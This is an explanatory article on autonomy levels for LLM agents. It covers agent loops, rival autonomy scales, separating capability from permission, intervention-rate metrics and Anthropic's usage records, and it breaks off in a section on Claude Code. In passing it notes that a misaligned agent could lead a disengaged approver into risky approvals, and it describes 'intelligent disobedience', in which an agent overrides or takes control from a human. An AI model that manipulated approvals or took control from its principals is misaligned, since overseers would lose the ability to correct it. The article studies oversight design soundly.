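# Autonomy levels for LLM agents: how task length, persistence, learned skills and human intervention define them

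## What an LLM agent does and what an autonomy level grades

An autonomy level is a grade for how far an artificial intelligence (AI) agent works without people. Several scales of such levels exist, and they do not all measure the same thing. The agents covered here run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM can write a command to delete a file, but it needs other software to run the command and return the result as text. The model can then use that result to write its next command. An LLM agent is an LLM working with tools in this loop.

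Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of an agent in the literature, and the leading companies' definitions differ too. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". If an agent must be independent, a system that asks its user before every step barely qualifies, so few agents would sit at the bottom of any autonomy scale. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the loop as the test and don't count a system without one as an agent for their purposes. That test doesn't specify how much a person is involved, so the agents that pass it can vary in autonomy.

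### From a model to an agent

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. The harness has to determine which observations reach the model, which actions the model may take, where long-term records go and how the outcome is checked, because the model alone does not determine these things (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*). Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them built to write and repair software. They described each harness by the same seven parts, which run the loop, connect to the model, execute tools, manage memory, apply permissions, coordinate any helper agents and accept extensions. Some harnesses leave a part out on purpose. The smallest, a research baseline called mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and offers the model one tool, the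 command line. OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines. According to Barbaste and colleagues, most of the extra code in the large products serves safety, user experience and extensibility rather than getting the task done.

A tool is a function that the harness can run, such as searching the web or reading a file. To call a tool, the model outputs text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. The harness checks whether the permissions allow the call, runs it if they do, and returns the result to the model as text.

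All this text has to fit into the context window, the most text a model can take into account in one call. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the limit covers both the model's input and its output.

### The loop, step by step

Most agents follow a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Researchers could already make a model write out its reasoning before an answer, or make it output actions. *ReAct* has the model alternate between the two.

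In the paper's notation, the agent at step t has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of every observation o and action a so far. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action given that context. An ordinary agent chooses actions such as "go to cabinet 1" from a set A. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An output from L is called a thought. It only adds an entry to the context, cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ), on which later outputs depend. It doesn't change the outside world or produce an observation.

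Suppose a baker asks an agent which of three flour mills has raised its price most since January. An invented run might go like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prices should be in the invoices folder. | List the folder | Three files: january, june, june-corrections |
| 2 | January gives the starting prices. | Read january | Mill A 0.80, Mill B 0.95, Mill C 0.70 |
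| 3 | June gives the current prices. | Read june | Mill A 0.88, Mill B 0.97, no entry for Mill C |
| 4 | Mill C is missing; the corrections file may have it. | Read june-corrections | Mill C 0.84 |
| 5 | The rises are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.14. | Finish with the answer "Mill C" | None; the run is over |

A fixed script that compared the January and June files would have failed at the gap in step 3. The agent's loop adds the gap to the context, so the next action can deal with it.

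A user's message usually starts the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness places general instructions, the list of tools, a description of the permissions and the current working folder before the user's message. The model then produces either a tool call or a final message. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the user gets a reply.

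That growing prompt is the loop's memory. Codex sends the whole history with each request, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Long histories therefore take a lot of processing. *kw-bench* (2026), a benchmark of real-world tasks, compares four harnesses that share the same basic loop but differ in almost everything else. Over a run, one harness fed 277,000 characters of tool output back to the model and another fed back 6.78 million, and the model had to process that output again on every later call. When a conversation in Codex passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step known as compaction. mini-SWE-agent has no such mechanism, so a run stops when the history outgrows the context window.

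Runs end in several ways. ReAct gave the model a "finish" action for its question-answering tasks and capped the number of steps at seven for one set of questions and five for another, because more steps did not help. In Codex, the turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. That message may be an answer or a question, and with a question the agent hands a decision back to a person. Limits on cost or steps can also end a run. Some harnesses can now extend a run instead. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands has a mode in which a second model judges each finished run and can send the agent back to work without a person asking for it.

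### What the loop did in 2022 and does now

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two tasks that required many actions. One was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where the goal might be to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. The researchers gave Google's PaLM-540B two worked examples in its prompt, with no further training, and ran it on 134 new games. They compared ReAct with prompts that used the same examples with the thoughts removed, and with the published results of BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task. The best of six ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best actions-only prompt and 37% for BUTLER. Picking the best of six prompts raises any method's score, but even the worst ReAct prompt reached 48%.

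The other test, WebShop, is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The agent has to buy an item that meets a written request, such as one for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish below a given price. Across 500 requests, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the actions-only version and 59.6% for human experts.

The reason ReAct did better is less clear than the scores suggest. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) retested ReAct on ALFWorld with four later models and varied the worked examples. When they moved all the thoughts to the front of an example, so that thinking and acting no longer alternated, success rose for the three OpenAI models (from 23.3% to 43.3% for GPT-4) and fell somewhat for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Performance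 collapsed when the examples came from a different household task. They concluded that the gains came mainly from the resemblance between the examples and the test. Claude Opus fits that account less well, since its success dropped from 56.6% to 30% when an empty phrase replaced the content of the thoughts. The criticism concerns the thoughts and the examples, since every variant kept the cycle of action and observation.

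All eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined still use some variation of the ReAct cycle, and the model inside has changed most. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on 45 software-repair tasks that annotators had estimated would take a person at least an hour. In mini-SWE-agent, a harness with a single tool and a plain loop, the weakest model passed 15 tasks in one run and 13 in another, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37. Switching a given model to a different harness typically changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning it in the same harness, although a few pairings of model and harness showed real differences.

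A loop that once put soap bottles away in a text game now carries out software repairs that would take a person an hour or more. But an autonomy level grades the human role, and that was the same in the 2022 and 2026 benchmark runs, where nobody stepped in while the agent worked. Yao and colleagues also had a person intervene in an ALFWorld game that the agent had failed. The person deleted a false sentence from one of the agent's thoughts and added hints to another, and the agent then succeeded. The human role changed while the model and the loop stayed the same, so knowing that a system runs a ReAct loop, or how good its model is, is not enough to determine its autonomy level.

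### Capability, agency and autonomy

Capability, agency and autonomy are easy to confuse. Capability is how well an agent performs tasks, regardless of who supervises it. Agency is what the agent can act on with its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the extent to which it operates without human involvement.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy using the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. The agent runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. It has high autonomy but low agency, because it can affect almost nothing. An agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, but asks its user before each step, has much more agency and less autonomy. These descriptions don't show how capable either agent is, since the calculator agent may get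 its sums wrong and the agent that asks before each step may do excellent work.

Unsupervised agents fail fairly often. Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct's failed answers to factual questions and attributed 47% of them to faulty reasoning, a category that included runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. An agent stuck in such a loop, with nobody intervening, is still operating autonomously even though it is making no progress.

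Permissions affect both agency and autonomy, which can make the two hard to tell apart. A rule that forbids an agent to delete files reduces its agency. If the rule instead requires a person's approval before the agent deletes files, the agent can still do everything it could before, but it has less autonomy.

Feng and colleagues conclude from the separation that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can choose how often the agent must involve its user without changing the model, the tools or the setting. Codex is a small example of this, because its user can change the approval mode mid-conversation. The harness then appends a message with the new permission rules, while the model and the loop stay the same.

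Definitions of autonomy differ, however. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Reid and colleagues define it as the degree to which an agent "can decide on and execute actions independently", and Lassiter and Bent likewise describe it as a capacity. A very capable agent under a strict approval rule would rate low by the first definition, but could rate high by the others if a reader takes "capacity" literally. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent that checks every step with a supervising AI system has a heavily involved user but no human involvement.

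In practice, the properties also tend to be correlated, since people have good reason to supervise an agent less when it is more reliable. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy but argue that it does not determine it. The calculator example is enough to show this.

### What a level can express

An autonomy level is a grade on an ordered scale. If the scale grades human involvement, an agent at level 4 works with less of it than an agent at level 2. The levels give only the order, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, and level 4 does not mean twice the autonomy of level 2.

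An average autonomy level depends partly on how the levels are numbered. An agent that works at level 1 on one job and level 5 on another averages 3, the same as an agent that works at level 3 on both. If the five levels were renumbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, their order would stay the same, but the first agent's average would rise to 5.5 while the second's stayed at 3, even though neither agent had changed.

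Autonomy scales use different combinations of four factors. The human role is what a person does while the agent works, from directing each step to only watching. Task length is how long a sequence of actions the agent can complete. Persistence is whether the agent's goals, state and knowledge outlast a context window, a session or a task. Accumulated skills are procedures the agent stores and reuses, such as the programs written by Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft.

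An agent can rank high on one of these and low on another. The calculator agent would rank at the top for the human role, since no person is involved, and near the bottom for task length, since each sum takes only a moment. If it discards each sum after finishing it, it has no persistence or accumulated skills to grade.

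## Scales that grade an agent by what the human does

Engineers were grading the human role decades before LLM agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and listed ten ways to divide a decision between the operator and a computer. In the version engineers usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if the computer decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

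Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator doesn't respond. The action waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Those ten levels describe a single decision, and most jobs involve more than that. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a system's work into four types of function: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. An agent that handles a company's unpaid bills might collect and check them without help, suggest which ones to pay first, and send no money until the bookkeeper presses a button. It would rank high for acquiring and analyzing information and much lower for carrying out the payment. A single number for the whole agent would hide that the bookkeeper still controls the money. Parasuraman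 and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work instead of simply removing it. In this example, the bookkeeper no longer adds up bills but has to judge suggestions about bills that no person has read.

The car industry settled on a single number to rate driving automation. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that first appeared in 2014, has six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). The level depends on how the person and the system divide the driving, and on who takes over when something goes wrong. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the user has to be ready to respond when it requests help, according to Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry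 *level 3*.

SAE defines a person's role by the system's design, regardless of what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. By the same rule, a user who approves every request from an agent without reading it is still an approver, and the agent's level stays the same even though nobody checks its work. Users may also be unsure which role they have. Lassiter and Bent describe research by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it might go.

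Driving automation levels also apply to the feature in use, not to the whole car, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. Similarly, the level of a coding agent such as Codex can change during a conversation, because the user can change its approval mode. SAE described its levels as "descriptive rather than normative" in an early summary, *automated driving*, meaning that a higher number is not a recommendation.

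### One report request at five levels

Feng and colleagues applied this kind of scale to AI agents, naming five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate all five with the same request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent shares a computer with the user and can operate its graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level.

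At level 1 the user is the operator and does the planning. For example, the agent suggests search terms when the user opens a web browser, summarizes a report when the user clicks for a summary, and offers to complete lines of code when the user opens a code editor. The agent might be capable of planning the whole project, but it leaves that to the user. It acts when the user calls on it, and if it suggests something unprompted, it waits for approval. The user never has to take over because they are in control throughout. Feng and colleagues consider this level well suited to high-stakes work that requires expertise, and to people who want to develop the skill themselves.

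At level 2 the user is a collaborator, and both user and agent can plan. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly before dividing up the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarizes reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyzes the data, and both can put their findings in a shared document. When the agent runs into a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides it can skip the article. The user can also take over the agent's work at any time, for instance after noticing that it is repeating searches or citing papers that don't exist. Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at this level.

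At level 3, where the user is a consultant, the user may no longer be able to take over directly. The agent makes the plan and leads the work, and the user can comment on the plan but not freely edit it. In the example, the user thinks that data analysis should wait until the research questions are ready for review, and the agent responds with a new plan that leaves the analysis out. While working, the agent asks the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look and whether its references are reliable. It also asks for things only the user has, such as passwords. The user can pause the agent, request changes to earlier work and have steps repeated, but only through the agent.

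At level 4 the user is an approver. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for feedback. It then chooses the datasets and methods, and contacts the user only when it can't continue alone or when an action is consequential enough to need approval. If an analysis tool requires an access key, the agent asks the user for one. If the user has none, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool.

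At level 5, the user is an observer, and the agent never consults them. The agent plans, revises its plan when it meets an obstacle, writes and runs the analysis, and delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't give any input. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can compound over many steps. They make an exception for closed environments where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. They also suggest that involving a person could sometimes make the result worse, if the material is too complex for that person to follow.

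According to Feng and colleagues, contact between the user and the agent peaks at level 2 rather than falling steadily from level 1 to level 5, because a level 1 operator can work alone for long stretches while level 2 collaborators have to keep each other informed. The number of messages would therefore be a poor measure of an agent's level.

Levels 3 and 4 are also hard to tell apart. A level 4 agent is supposed to contact its user only about obstacles and consequential actions, but in the example it also asks the user to confirm that the report will be a casual document with bullet points, which is hardly an obstacle or a consequential action. Feng and colleagues distinguish the levels by the form of the question. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks for a yes or no. But a developer could turn every open question into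 a yes-or-no question without reducing the number of interruptions, and two people could then reasonably disagree about the agent's level.

Another problem with yes-or-no questions is that people get used to answering yes. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep an approver from rubber-stamping. They also raise the possibility that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually lead a disengaged user to approve risky actions.

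### Naming the AI's role instead of the user's

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines six autonomy levels, named for the AI's role in relation to the user rather than the user's role. The levels are part of a larger scheme for grading progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

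Level 0 is work without AI, such as sketching on paper. At level 1 the AI is a tool. The human fully controls the task and uses AI for routine parts, as with a grammar checker. At level 2 the AI is a consultant that does a substantial part of the work, but only when a human asks, for example to summarize a set of documents. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator, and the human and AI coordinate their goals and tasks. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the interaction, while the human gives guidance and feedback or performs subtasks. At level 5 it is an agent, which Morris and colleagues define as fully autonomous AI. Their example is a personal assistant that runs on its own, which they considered out of reach in 2023.

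Both scales have a consultant level, but the consultant is the AI in the scale of Morris and colleagues and the user in the scale of Feng and colleagues. If a developer advertises an agent that works "at the consultant level", a customer who knows the first scale would expect to lead the work and call on the AI when needed, while a customer who knows the second would expect the agent to lead and call on the customer. The level numbers do little to prevent this confusion, since consultant is level 2 in the first scale and level 3 in the second. "Collaborator" causes less trouble because it describes both parties equally well, although it is level 3 in the first scale and level 2 in the second.

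The word "agent" can also mislead, because Morris and colleagues use it only for the top level of their scale. An LLM agent that needs approval for its actions would not count as "AI as an Agent".

On the older scale, by Morris and colleagues, a level 5 AI works without continuous oversight but consults a human when appropriate, whereas at level 5 of the newer scale the user has no way to give input. An assistant that managed a family's finances for a year and contacted the family twice about unusual charges could qualify for level 5 on the older scale but could reach level 4 at most on the newer one.

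### Knowing when to hand control back

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapted the levels used for cars to artificial agents in general, using mostly physical machines as examples. At level 0, a factory arm repeats a fixed sequence of motions, even if the part it should pick up is missing. At level 1, an agent supports what a human does, like a grammar checker whose corrections take effect only if the writer accepts them. At level 2, an agent handles well-defined subtasks alone, like a robot vacuum that cleans a room but needs help to get past a new obstacle.

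At Level 3, the agent has full autonomy in some conditions and must decide for itself when to transfer control back to a human. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding. Deciding to stop and pass a question or a task to a person is called escalation.

A robot that stitches perfectly but can't recognize unexpected bleeding would fail at level 3. A slower robot that reliably recognized it could work at that level, because the surgeon would be back in time. The level therefore depends on whether the agent can tell an ordinary case from one it shouldn't handle alone. It also depends on whether the human is available, since a level 3 car needs a user who is ready to respond and the robot needs a surgeon who is still in the building.

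At level 4, the agent acts autonomously and continuously within constraints, and a human can override it. For example, a warehouse robot moves stock around a fenced site, and a supervisor can redirect it at any time. At level 5, no human oversees the agent. For example, a digital farm manager decides on planting, irrigation and harvesting, communicates directly with the machinery and revises its own long-term strategy.

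Mirsky pairs these levels with a second scale for "intelligent disobedience", in which an agent overrides an instruction to serve the person's larger purpose. The model for level 2 is a guide dog that refuses to step into traffic. At level 3 the agent may take control from the human for a while, as when a surgical robot detects bleeding and pauses a surgeon's suturing. None of the user roles that Feng and colleagues describe cover this case. They let a user in the collaborator role take work from the agent, but not the other way around.

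### Where the three scales line up

The table below matches levels by what the human does. The last column notes where the match is only approximate or fails.

| What the human does | Feng and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Mirsky | Problem with the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI, or programs a fixed routine | No level | 0: no AI | 0: no autonomy | One level 0 has no AI at all; the other has a machine that can't adapt |
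| Leads the work and calls on the AI | 1: user as operator | 1: AI as tool; 2: AI as consultant | 1: support | Morris and colleagues divide this arrangement by how large a part the AI plays |
| Shares the work with the AI | 2: user as collaborator | 3: AI as collaborator | 2: occasional autonomy | Mirsky's robot vacuum does a subtask alone and takes no part in wider planning |
| Gives guidance while the AI leads | 3: user as consultant | 4: AI as expert | No level | Mirsky has no level based on advice |
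| Responds when the AI can't or shouldn't go on alone | 4: user as approver | No level | 3: limited autonomy | An approver signs off and the agent carries on; Mirsky's surgeon takes over the work |
| Can override an AI that rarely needs help | No level | No level | 4: full autonomy under constraints | Feng and colleagues allow direct takeover at level 2 but describe none at level 4 |
| Watches, or is absent | 5: user as observer | 5: AI as agent | 5: full autonomy | The AI in Morris and colleagues' level 5 still consults humans |

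Most of the gaps arise because the human role has two parts that can vary separately. One is how often the agent turns to the human, and the other is what the human can do without waiting for the agent. Both are small at the top of the scale of Feng and colleagues, so one number seems to describe them. The two parts differ for Mirsky's warehouse robot. It hardly ever needs to ask for anything, which would put it near level 5 of the user roles, but a supervisor can override it at any moment, which is a level 2 power. An LLM agent has the same profile if its user has switched off all approval requests but can still stop it and edit its files.

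Morris and colleagues acknowledge, citing the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that high automation can coexist with high human control, but their levels don't record the two separately. An easy fix could be to give an agent one grade for how much it asks of people and another for how much control people keep, much as Parasuraman and colleagues graded each function separately in 2000.

### Does capability decide the level?

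Differences in what the levels are called are fairly easy to work around. It is harder to reconcile the view that a developer can freely choose an agent's level with the view that the agent's capability determines it.

Feng and colleagues hold that autonomy is a design decision. Their best argument is the report request, for which they describe five different arrangements of the same model, tools and computer. If the agent's capability fixed its level, only one of these arrangements would be possible. They add that a developer can let a much weaker agent work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

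Feng and colleagues also object to the idea that powerful capabilities belong at the higher levels. They find this suggested in the scale by Morris and colleagues and in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), where an agent's level rises as the user provides less input and the developers write less of the code that determines what it does. That paper warns that people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous. Feng and colleagues reply that better models also improve agents at low levels. A level 1 agent with a stronger model makes more useful suggestions without the operator giving up any control.

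The case for linking autonomy level to capability is that an arrangement works only if the AI system is capable enough for it. If the system makes frequent mistakes and can't tell when it has made one, a person who steps back loses the chance to correct them. Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by performance, from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better) through "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "Expert" (the 90th percentile) and "Exceptional" (the 99th) to "Superhuman". They then list the grades at which each autonomy level becomes possible or likely. A general-purpose system would probably have to be Competent to serve as a collaborator, Expert to lead the work and Exceptional to be fully autonomous.

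Morris and colleagues present these thresholds as predictions. They did not test whether, for example, an AI system at the 90th percentile can lead a project while one at the 80th can't. They also expected a general system's capability to vary by task, so it might be ready for a high autonomy level on the tasks it does best. In September 2023 they graded ChatGPT and its competitors Emerging overall but Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. A single capability grade is therefore a poor guide to whether such a model should do a particular job unsupervised.

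Both sides of the dispute accept that a developer may give a capable system little autonomy. Morris and colleagues write that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them", and that designers need not choose the highest level available. They note that even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a learner will still need one that can't. They also list example risks for each autonomy level, from a loss of human skill at level 1 to misalignment and concentrated power at level 5, which give a designer reasons to stay below the maximum.

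Companies have started to do this deliberately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each system one grade for capability, from C1 to C5, and another for the autonomy the company allows, from A1 to A5. The number of the autonomy grade can't be higher than that of the capability grade. Reviewers assess capability first, then choose the autonomy grade according to the possible damage, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who is accountable.

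Their first example finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is graded C4 because it can break the goal "find and fix data gaps" into steps and carry them out. The company runs it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it. The second example helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can plan and use tools at grade C3, but it runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because an engineer can't undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues add that the company could move the first system to A2 and back without reassessing its capability.

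The two examples show that an organization can set a system's autonomy below its capability and keep track of both. They can't establish that the procedure prevents accidents, because both systems are at one company and were described by the people who designed the procedure. Zheng and colleagues leave its evaluation to future work.

The rule a ≤ c also conflicts with how Feng and colleagues rate the unsupervised calculator agent, which they call highly autonomous. Under the ExxonMobil procedure, a system that only returns results when called has a capability of C1, so its autonomy can be no higher than A1. Morris and colleagues would not place the calculator agent at level 5 either, since they expect that level to require an Exceptional or Superhuman general system. Zheng and colleagues do write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but that is hard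 to reconcile with their table unless reviewers judge capability for the job at hand rather than in general.

Much of the conflict comes from the word "unlock", which Morris and colleagues use for the point at which people could successfully deploy and adopt an arrangement. A developer can still leave a weak agent to work alone, but it will do the work badly unless the work is as easy as the calculator's. Feng and colleagues count that agent as autonomous because their definition concerns how a developer designed it to operate, not whether it succeeds. Both claims can be true of the same agent, because the developer chooses how much it involves people, and its capability affects how well that choice turns out.

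Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "autonomous", which Feng and colleagues do not use entirely consistently. They propose a test that would grade an agent by the least user involvement it needs to pass a set of tasks. A weak agent would get a low grade even if its developer had designed it to run alone. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) avoids the problem by using separate levels for the degree of supervision and for autonomy as a capability, so readers know which of the two a number refers to.

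Combining autonomy and capability in one scale still has an advantage, since a single number is easier to remember and teach. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data Agents* for agents that manage and analyze data. Their six levels, modeled on those for cars, explicitly tie together autonomy, capability and responsibility, which they hope will help people see through exaggerated marketing. The lower levels show the human role clearly. At level 2, people design the sequence of work and the agent carries out the steps, while at level 3 the agent designs the sequence and people supervise. At level 4, the agent already works without supervision or instructions. At level 5 it also invents new methods, which is a difference in capability, so the distinction between levels 4 and 5 doesn't help someone decide how closely to watch an agent.

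The view of autonomy as a design decision is weakest where an agent has to choose when to involve a person, because choosing well depends on how capable the agent is. A developer can build some of the user roles into the harness with any model. The harness can block every action until the operator approves it, give a collaborator a takeover button, or give an observer only logs and an off-switch. It can also require an approver's signature for every payment above a fixed sum, since that only takes comparing two numbers. It can't guarantee that the agent will ask before every consequential action, because someone or something first has to recognize which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of level 4, and the timing of questions to the user among those of level 3. Mirsky makes such timing a requirement for level 3, and Morris and colleagues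 suggest that their top three levels may work well only if the AI has learned when to ask for help.

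## Measuring how often people step in

A person described as an approver might sign off on two actions a day or two hundred. To compare how often people step in with different agents, researchers have to count interventions, meaning the times a person approves, corrects, interrupts or takes over an agent's work. They can count in several ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same work.

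Suppose a shop owner spends an afternoon using an agent to update the prices and descriptions on a website. Each turn begins when the owner sends a message and ends when the agent stops. The session has 20 turns. The median turn lasts two minutes and the longest lasts 15. The agent takes 100 actions, of which 90 run automatically and ten wait for the owner's approval. The owner interrupts the agent in two turns, and in three others the agent stops to ask a question. Only 25 of the actions involve a consequential decision, such as changing a price, and these include all ten that wait for approval.

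| Measure | How to calculate it | The shop owner's session | What could change it without any change in supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per session | Approvals, corrections, interruptions and takeovers ÷ sessions | 12 | Longer sessions |
| Unattended run time | Clock time until the agent stops or a person steps in | Median 2 minutes, longest 15 | A faster model |
| Automatic approval share | Actions that run without approval ÷ all actions | 90% | An agent that splits harmless work into more actions |
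| Interruption rate | Interrupted turns ÷ all turns | 10% | Shorter turns, which leave less time to interrupt |
| Escalation rate | Turns the agent ends with a question ÷ all turns | 15% | Vaguer instructions |
| Mandatory intervention rate | Required human gates ÷ consequential decisions | 0.4 | A broader definition of "consequential" |

The 12 interventions in the first row leave out the owner's three answers to the agent's questions. Including them would bring the total to 15, so a figure for interventions per session is hard to interpret without the counting rule. The counting rule also affects figures for automatic approval. A company that counted only sessions in which every action ran automatically would record this session as zero, although 90% of its actions needed no approval.

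### Required gates

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of agents that work on chemistry, proposed the mandatory intervention rate:

R = N_gate / N_decision

N_gate is the number of mandatory human gates, and N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work can't continue without it. If a scientist must check a procedure before a laboratory robot runs it, that check is a gate. Watching the robot with a hand on the emergency stop, setting limits beforehand and inspecting results afterwards don't count. Questions an agent chooses to ask are a borderline case, since no rule requires them but the work may have to wait for an answer.

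Two agents at the same level can have very different values of R. Suppose two agents handle refunds for an online shop, and each decides on the same 200 requests in a week. The first needs a signature for any refund above $500, which applies to six requests, so R = 6/200 = 0.03. The second needs a signature for any refund above $20, which applies to 120 requests, so R = 120/200 = 0.6. Both agents are at level 4 of the scale by Feng and colleagues because the user is an approver in both cases. But if each signature takes a minute, the first agent's approver spends six minutes a week signing, and the second's spends two hours.

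The second approver doesn't necessarily exercise twenty times as much control. If the six largest refunds make up $9,000 of the $15,000 total, the first approver reviews 3% of the decisions but 60% of the money. The second reviews more of the money but has to read 120 similar requests, which makes it more tempting to approve them unread. Careful reviews and reflexive clicks both count as one gate each in R.

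R also depends on what counts as a decision. If the second agent's developer counted 1,800 routine lookups as decisions, R would fall from 0.6 to 0.06, but the approver would do the same amount of work each week.

Li and colleagues suggest supplementing levels with the rate, because systems at the same level can depend on people to very different degrees. Their four-level scale for chemistry agents ranks an agent by the largest feedback loop it can reliably complete with no mandatory gate inside it. A level 2 agent revises its plans or candidates using computed results, and a level 3 agent also runs a physical experiment and responds to what happens. They place AutoLabs, which writes and corrects procedures for laboratory hardware, at level 2 because a person has to verify its procedures before the equipment runs them. If a similar workflow had 50 consequential decisions and this one gate,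 R would be 0.02, but the gate would still keep the agent out of level 3.

An intervention rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the agent may have run unattended or a user may have watched every action, ready to stop it. Telling these cases apart requires records of what people do while agents work.

### Anthropic's records of real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Others came from its public API, which thousands of customers use to connect their own software to Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not reliably link API requests into sessions, so it examined a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls for the API data.

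Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so they had Claude, Anthropic's own model, classify them, for example by how complex a task was and whether a person was involved. They checked these labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none.

That error matters for the API results. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But it couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the agent's work later, so some calls may have had more oversight than they appeared to.

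Claude also rated the autonomy and risk of each tool call from 1 to 10. Automated checks of a system's health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are useful for comparing kinds of action, but an 8 has no fixed meaning. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests rather than real work.

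These results cover only one company's models. Claude Code users mostly write software, and software engineering also made up nearly half of the API calls. The sampling method contributes to that share, because a job with hundreds of tool calls has hundreds of chances to enter the sample. The results could be quite different in law or medicine.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

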